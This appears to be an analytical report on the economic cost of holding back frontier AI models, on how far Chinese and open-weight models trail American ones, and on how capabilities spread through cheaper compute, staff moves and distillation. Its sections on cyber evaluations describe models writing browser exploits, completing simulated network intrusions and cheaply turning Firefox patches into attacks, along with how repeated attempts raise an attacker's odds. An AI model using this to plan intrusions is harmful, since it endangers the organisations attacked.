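A delay could also affect national output through spending on data centres, computers and software. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimate how much this spending adds to US growth. Their method follows from how statisticians calculate gross domestic product (GDP):

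GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. The two cancel out in GDP because the server was made abroad. Only the American part of the spending, such as construction work and software, directly raises American output.

In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to the annual growth rate before imports are subtracted, but only 0.14 points after, according to the Fed paper cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after imports, while the whole economy grew 2.1%. These estimates include some ordinary office computers and software, so AI's true share is probably a little lower.

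They also measure growth in spending, not its level. If companies had kept building in early 2026 at the previous quarter's pace, AI construction would have added nothing to growth instead of the 0.73 points, and the economy would have grown at about 1.4%. AI construction would subtract from growth only if spending fell.

Investment in information processing equipment was still rising fast in the third quarter, at a rate of 37.4%, while the US economy grew at 3.4%, according to the first official estimate in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant later put growth at 4.3% and cited analysts who thought imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 points off it. The same equipment had already counted as investment, so this doesn't mean AI reduced growth.

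### What a slump in AI investment would do

The International Monetary Fund modelled a sharp fall in AI investment in October 2026. In its scenario, disappointing profits or productivity gains lead companies to cut spending, and share prices drop steeply. By 2028 US output is 1.8% lower and world output 1.1% lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). An IMF official told Reuters that even this scenario was unlikely to cause a global recession.

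Much of the damage would come through household wealth, because people spend more when their shares are worth more. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if American households' real wealth failed to grow in 2026, consumption would grow about one percentage point less and GDP about two-thirds of a point less. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December could have kept that wealth from growing.

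If AI companies built less, other industries could offset some of the loss by building more, although workers and materials would take time to move. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes businesses that can't find construction workers because data centres have hired them, and computer prices that rose at a 13.1% rate after falling for decades.

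An American rule that reduced orders for AI hardware would also hurt the countries that supply it, even if they had no say in the rule. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) names South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand among the countries whose growth forecasts have improved because they sell this hardware.

A short hold is unlikely to start such a slump. The IMF's scenario begins when investors decide that AI won't earn enough, and they would learn little about that from two or three weeks without one model. Companies raised their spending plans after the June suspension. Even the calls in September for a general slowdown lowered the S&P 500 by only 0.5% in a day.

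### Does slow adoption make a delay cheap?

Better models raise output only when people use them well, and that takes time. Soto and colleagues note that AI regularly speeds up particular tasks in experiments, but these gains don't yet show clearly in national productivity. If a programmer writes code 10% faster but waits just as long for someone to test it, the company may deliver little more. With earlier technologies of similar scope, measured productivity gains came years after the investment.

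Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan extend this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Normal Tech, 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil), Narayanan and Kapoor expected the largest economic effects to take decades.

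The loss from a month's delay depends on what companies do during that month. Suppose a model's benefit to the economy would grow steadily from zero to $100 million a day over two years and then stay there. In the first 30 days it would produce about $62 million in total. If companies use a 30-day delay to train staff and reorganise work with older models, they can catch up once the new one arrives, and the economy loses only about $62 million. If they can't start until they have the new model, every later stage also comes 30 days late, and the loss reaches $3 billion, spread over two years.

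Most companies are probably closer to the first case, since little of what they have to learn is specific to one model. The next generation also tends to arrive within months, so a single model's benefits usually don't have two years to build up.

Slow adoption does less to limit the loss from a hold where people already rely on AI. A programmer who works with Opus all day can switch to Fable by choosing it from a menu and benefit that afternoon, so users like this lose out from the first day of a hold.

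As a rough estimate, suppose that AI raises US output by 1% and that a new model would make AI a tenth more useful. The held model is then worth 0.1% of output, or about $82 million a day in a $30 trillion economy. A 19-day hold would cost $1.6 billion if every user would have switched at once, and $160 million if only a tenth would have. The IMF's slump would cost an economy of that size about $540 billion a year. If a hold raised the probability of that slump by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be $540 million, so the hold's effect on confidence could matter as much as the missing model.

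### What a longer pause might cost

A pause in development costs more per month than a hold on one finished model, because the models people have fall further behind the ones they would have had. A forecast of AI's effect on productivity gives a starting point for estimating the loss. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu calculated that over ten years companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the work in the economy and save about 14.4% of the cost of that work. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% across the economy.

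If that gain arrived evenly, a one-year pause would leave US output about 0.066%, or roughly $20 billion, lower in each later year until developers caught up. The actual loss would be smaller, because this estimate assumes that all progress stops during the pause, and companies would keep finding uses for existing models.

Acemoglu's forecast is probably too low, because he estimated cost savings from two studies of early AI tools, one of writing tasks and one of customer support. Models can now complete whole projects on their own. If the true gain is ten times larger, the pause costs $200 billion a year. Any such estimate depends much more on how useful future AI is than on exactly how long the pause lasts.

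### Losses in medicine and security

GDP is a poor measure of some of the most serious losses. If a new drug would save 12,000 lives a year and a delay means patients get it a month late, about 1,000 people die who would have lived. Nobody can make up for those deaths later, and they hardly appear in national output.

Whether a hold on an AI model would delay a new drug depends on the slowest step in developing it. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the objection that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, discovering another one a month late may not delay treatment for any patient. But Kapoor and colleagues don't accept slow trials as a permanent limit, and they want to speed up testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. If that succeeds, discovery will more often be the slowest step, and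 delaying a useful model will do more harm.

They argue similarly that delay in general can buy time to shape a technology, but can also become a way of protecting the status quo. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Such rules harm people who would otherwise have avoided a crash or won a case, usually without their ever finding out.

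Computer security can benefit quickly from a better model, because a defender can use it to find a flaw today and often repair it within days. If a hold delays the search by two weeks, the loss is small unless an attacker finds the flaw first and steals data, since a later repair cannot undo the theft. The model could also help attackers, so withholding it from everyone may prevent more break-ins than it causes.

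How much defenders lose depends heavily on whether the hold exempts them. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 let a few approved organisations use the model, whereas the order against Anthropic at first cut off access to Mythos 5 even for the security partners who were using it to look for flaws.

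## How far behind the leading models are other developers?

The leading American developers usually match each other's public models within three or four months. The best Chinese and open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly four to nine months, and models small enough for a home computer trail by up to a year. Most of these gaps are longer than the two to three weeks for which the US government delayed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so a hold of that length on every American developer would probably end before a Chinese rival caught up. But the estimates vary a lot, depending on which tests researchers use and how they measure the gap in months.

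### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure a lag by choosing a score that a leading model has reached and counting the months until another developer's model reaches it. Comparing the developers' best scores on a single date is simpler, but the gap in points can change sharply from one day to the next.

Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 on 1 January, one that scores 110 on 1 May and one that scores 120 on 1 September. A follower's model, also released on 1 September, scores 104.

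- The follower has taken eight months to match the leader's score of 100.
- The leader passed 104 on 1 May, so the follower is four months behind if the count starts there.
- On 1 September the gap is 16 points. If the leader had launched its new model a day later, the gap that day would have been 6 points.

The eight-month figure is the right one for judging a hold on the January model, because customers waited that long for another developer to offer the same capability. Many published lags are based on the shorter count.

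Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI produces this index by combining many tests into a single score. Kimi K2.6 came out 8.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025. The leaders had passed Kimi K2.6's score only five months before its release, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 153.5 in November. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the best public model. The gap grew to 7.8 points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

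A measured lag also covers only scores the follower has already matched. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests. That matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet tell how long Z.ai would take to reach that score.

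### The leading American companies

The table gives rough lags between American companies, calculated from Epoch AI's scores. Each lag is the number of days from a model's release until a competitor had a public model with at least the same score.

| Model to match | Score | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | – | 103 | 182 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 | – | 79 |
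| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 155.3 | 0 | 14 | – |

The 182-day figure overstates Anthropic's lag. Its Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and scored 149.9, which was below GPT-5's score by far less than the uncertainty in either score. Meta was slower than these three companies, taking 141 days to match Gemini 3 Pro.

Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and these figures are consistent with this. They also suggest that an order against a single company would delay public access to a capability only briefly. If a government had held back Gemini 3 Pro alone for 30 days and OpenAI had kept to its schedule, the public would have got the capability from OpenAI 23 days late.

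The calculation stops in spring 2026, and more companies have joined the leading group since then. By mid-September, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, both had models ranked above Moonshot's best, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese and open-weight models are nearly the same group, because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and the leading American ones don't. Epoch AI tracks them with several kinds of test, brought together on its *Open-weight models* page. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluates Chinese models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. Ahmed (2026) gives the longest recent estimate of the lag,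 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Published | Models | Tests | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, from mathematics to cyber | About 8 | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 | Epoch AI |
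| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | Chinese models | General capability | Up to 9 | Ahmed |

The four-month average is low partly because Epoch AI used a lenient rule. An open-weight model counted as having caught up unless the leading model was significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the average rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and in a separate analysis Epoch AI found the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months.

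CAISI uses a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are AI models:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The lag is put at eight months because CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

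It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of a political agenda, reports in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI's data show American models extending their lead, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap. In cyber, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average for the general lag of open-weight models rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026.

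Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The longest gap was 14 months, the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4, and the shortest was four months. The 14-month figure no longer reflects the current gap, because Chinese companies had far less experience with large models then.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights 11 days later. The model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat both in one set of tests on building website front ends, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

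Moonshot took 84 days to pass GPT-5.5 on that index. The earliest public model with a higher score than Moonshot's Kimi K3 was Fable 5, released 37 days before Kimi K3. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag.

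Others thought the rankings flattered it. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and probably six, because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Moonshot's own results were mixed. Of the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

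Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models in hacking, the capability that had led the US government to intervene in June. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. In one, models had to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious outcome was being able to run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

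But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without human help. A model can be months behind and still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which it puts six to seven months behind in cyber, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. To estimate how much time a hold would gain, officials need the lag for the specific ability that worries them, which a general index doesn't measure.

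Kimi K3 also lost its high ranking quickly, dropping to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released several better models. A follower is usually closest to the leader on the day it releases a model, and then falls further behind until its next release. In late November Ahmed put Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47.

Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Kimi K3 is consistent with this upper limit, since all the current estimates of the lag fall within it. But it also shows that it is risky to treat the limit as the typical lag. A government that had counted on six months after GPT-5.5 would have had less than three according to the Artificial Analysis scores, although it would have had longer in cyber.

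### Models that run on consumer hardware

Some models that anyone can download are too large to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Most people who want to use a model this large have to rent servers, and the rental company may notice misuse.

Smaller models take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of leading models within a year. That estimate is now more than a year old, and leading models have improved quickly since then, but so have small ones, so the lag could now be shorter or longer. A year is still a reasonable planning figure for when a private individual can run a capability on a single machine, where nobody else can monitor it or switch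 it off.

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests without making it equally good at other work. *How far behind are open models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI found an even larger difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models two months older, but in CAISI's evaluation it was level only with those eight months older.

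Training towards the tests may not explain all of that difference, because CAISI also tested different skills. The table compares some of its results.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
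| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek appears to have almost caught up if we look only at mathematics, but a test can't measure how far ahead the best model is once every model scores above 90%. This is a reason for caution about figures such as the one in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in which the state newspaper China Daily reported that the performance gap had narrowed to about 3%. On an easy test, 3% may be the largest gap that the scores can show.

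The gap also varies with the length of the task. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber exercises but almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the result for long attacks weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. When a model stalls during a long attack, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks hacking skill or has lost track of the plan.

Lags measured between public models leave out the models that companies have not released. Suppose the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one. A follower six months behind the public model would then be nine months behind the internal one, unless the follower also had a better unreleased model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses an investigation at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that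 capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. If the gap between the leaders' internal and public models is growing, followers are further behind than public rankings suggest.

Finally, testers have to decide how much computing each model may use. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot reported Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort, which typically meant processing far more text than Fable or Sol did in similar tests. That makes Kimi K3 look closer to those models than it would if all three used the same amount of computing.

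However, comparing models on equal computing budgets can hide the advantage of a lower price. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt at its simulated attack. At the developers' list prices, such an attempt costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus.

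Repeated attempts help a model that sometimes succeeds, but not one that always fails at the same step. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated attack is 10% and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one success. The best-performing American models succeeded six or seven times out of ten. Real attackers would get fewer attempts because a failed attack can alert the victim, whereas AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

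### How much capability is a month?

The significance of a six-month lag depends on how much models improve in that time. One measure of improvement is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

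If a follower's horizon lags by the same number of months as its scores on other tests, the leader's horizon is longer by this factor:

factor = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Lag | Factor | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 22 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

A model six months behind could therefore do about a day's work in one go, while the leader could do more than three days' work. With a lag of 19 days, the length of Fable 5's suspension, the leader could do only about 1.13 times as much work as the model behind it.

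The conversion is rough. Chinese models that do well on short exercises but worse on long ones may have shorter horizons than those in the table. METR's tasks are also weak evidence about abilities such as designing a biological weapon, where progress may be faster or slower than in software.

A lag of the same length also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. In March 2025 METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months, so a six-month lag meant a difference of a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 now. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, writing that China was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". The lag of Chinese developers could therefore shrink in months while the gap in what their models can do grows.

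## How do capabilities pass from one developer to others?

Most ways a capability spreads don't depend on its public release. While a leader's model is on hold, other developers can rediscover its methods, hire people who know them, or wait until training becomes cheap enough. Only distillation and publishing weights clearly require the leader to give others access. American officials and people who know the Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress, so how much a hold would slow Chinese developers is also uncertain.

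### Independent discovery

A developer can match a rival without its help, because the leading companies train similar kinds of models on broadly similar data. To do so, it needs chips, electricity, data and engineers who can keep a very large training run going. Chips have become far more plentiful, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's computing capacity for AI has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

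Money alone is not enough to build a leading model, though. According to the same essay, written in spring 2026, only five companies had been able to spend the billions that such a model costs, and three of them, including Meta, had not succeeded despite spending it. By September, Meta had a model that ranked above the best Chinese one, so a rich company can apparently recover from a bad start.

The final training run may be a modest part of those billions. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's Chinese report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Developers also pay for experiments, many of which fail. A follower that knows which experiments succeeded can skip much of that work.

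### Falling costs help followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how a capability spreads as training gets cheaper. Chips turn money into computing operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(money))

Here f_h stands for the price performance of chips and f_a for the efficiency of algorithms. As both improve each year, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers reach capabilities that nobody had before (the performance effect).

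The access effect can be very large. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year and the price of computing stays the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. The table also shows how much effective computing can be bought with two fixed budgets, as a multiple of today's $100 million run.

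| Years from now | Cost of the fixed capability | Bought with $100 million | Bought with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | $33 million | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | $11 million | 9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 27 | 2.7 |

The developer with $10 million reaches today's capability after 2.1 years. By then, the developer with $100 million can train a model with ten times the effective compute of today's run, so the smaller developer is still behind.

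Cheaper chips would speed this up. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the price performance of machine learning chips doubled about every two years. If that continued, the $100 million run would cost about $5.6 million after two years.

Leaders also increase their spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the leader's effective computing grows 15-fold, while that of a follower with a fixed amount of computing grows only threefold. The gap can therefore widen even as every existing capability takes less computing to reproduce.

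The access effect matters more for a regulatory hold. Officials who fear that criminals will use a model to hack hospitals need to know when a second developer's model will be able to do the same, even if the leader has moved far beyond that level by then.

The leader's advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model can improve accuracy very little. If some dangerous task has a similar ceiling, followers will eventually do it as well as the leader.

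### How fast does the cost fall?

Several estimates are close to the threefold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, lists three: Epoch AI's finding that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months (2.8-fold a year), a threefold estimate based on the prices of open models, and Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

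*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls, and arrives at 2.5-fold a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate measures the computing needed to run a model that reaches a given score on science questions, which may fall at a different rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with earlier ones that they matched using less training computation. The reductions range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

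The choice of rate makes a large difference:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | $100 million run after two years | Years until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end of Tadepalli's range | $44 million | 5.7 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's central estimate | $16 million | 2.5 |
| 3-fold | Prices of open models | $11 million | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | $2.8 million | 1.3 |
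| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | $1 million | 1.0 |

Small developers may gain less from algorithmic progress than average estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many of the best-known improvements mainly help large training runs. An earlier study estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold over a decade, or 2.7-fold a year. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, the gain could be as low as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

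*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested how much a small developer could gain from public knowledge alone. It combined openly published training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in total, or 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than most estimates for leading models, perhaps because the experiment was small or because companies keep their best data and methods private.

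### What the acceleration at OpenAI implies

In November 2026 OpenAI published rare internal data on the log-perplexity of 13 of its models after pretraining. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

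If OpenAI keeps the methods behind its faster progress secret, the performance effect speeds up for OpenAI while its rivals' training costs fall no faster than before. A rival that continued at OpenAI's earlier pace would fall a further 0.13 behind in a year, compared with a difference of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. If the methods leak, everyone's training costs could fall faster than threefold a year, and a dangerous capability would spread sooner.

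Loss also falls when a company uses more computing power, so the faster decline does not show that training costs are now falling seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary progress at once. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The earlier pace was therefore unusually slow, which makes the later one look more dramatic.

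Loss also leaves out a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

A threefold yearly fall is still a reasonable assumption for followers, though the true rate could now be higher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributes much faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. A hold on release doesn't restrict developers from using their models internally for this work, so the leaders could keep pulling ahead during one.

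### Papers, staff and proof that something works

Companies used to publish many of their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies.

Chinese developers have been more open. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's published work, such as using only eight of a model's 256 specialised parts to process each fragment of text. American companies can use these techniques too, so knowledge also flows from followers to leaders.

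A public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible shows how much developers can gain by sharing. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. Contributors told METR in interviews that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and anyone who copies the published result doesn't have to repeat those attempts.

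People carry the same kind of knowledge when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Trade-secret law forbids departing researchers to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. California, where most leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

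Even a rival that learns nothing about the method benefits from knowing that a capability is possible. Suppose there are ten approaches to a problem, each costs $50 million to try, and success is worth $1 billion. A developer thinks there is only a 20% chance that any of them works, so its expected reward is $200 million. It would spend about $455 million on average, so it doesn't start. Then a competitor announces success with one of the ten. The developer still doesn't know which one, but it now expects to find it after five or six attempts, for about $275 million, so the $1 billion reward justifies the search.

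In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that models could solve much harder problems if they reasoned at length before answering, although OpenAI hid most of the reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Seeing that the approach worked may have helped DeepSeek, but it is hard to tell how much, because American agencies accuse DeepSeek of also having trained R1 on the outputs of other companies' models.

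Announcing a model is enough to prove that a capability is achievable, even if no customer can use the model. Disclosures made for safety reasons can therefore help competitors. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its loss figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

### Distillation and the dispute over China

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. The developer needs access to the stronger model but not to its weights. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The technique is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems.

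Distillation is especially attractive when computing power is scarce, because a developer can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to help build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

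In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. The advisory lists which models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity (Associated Press, 2026).

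China rejected the claims the next day, in a commerce ministry statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither China nor the United States has a clear legal definition of distillation, and that American companies had therefore lobbied the government instead of suing.

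An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, wrote in Just Security that distillation is part of the reason.

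Caixin reports that the advisory accuses Moonshot of using answers from Fable 5 in the later stages of Kimi K3's training. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and 15 days in July before Moonshot released Kimi K3. If the allegation is true, Moonshot gained something useful very quickly. But 18 days is too short to explain how the company built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, although it could have distilled older American models for longer.

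Developers also can't learn from a model's answers how to design a model or run thousands of chips together, and Chinese developers have published their own advances in both. But Chinese models do worse on private tests and long hacking tasks than on well-known benchmarks. Copying many good answers without acquiring all the skill behind them would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary training towards the benchmarks. Distillation has probably shortened the lag, but no available evidence shows by how many months.

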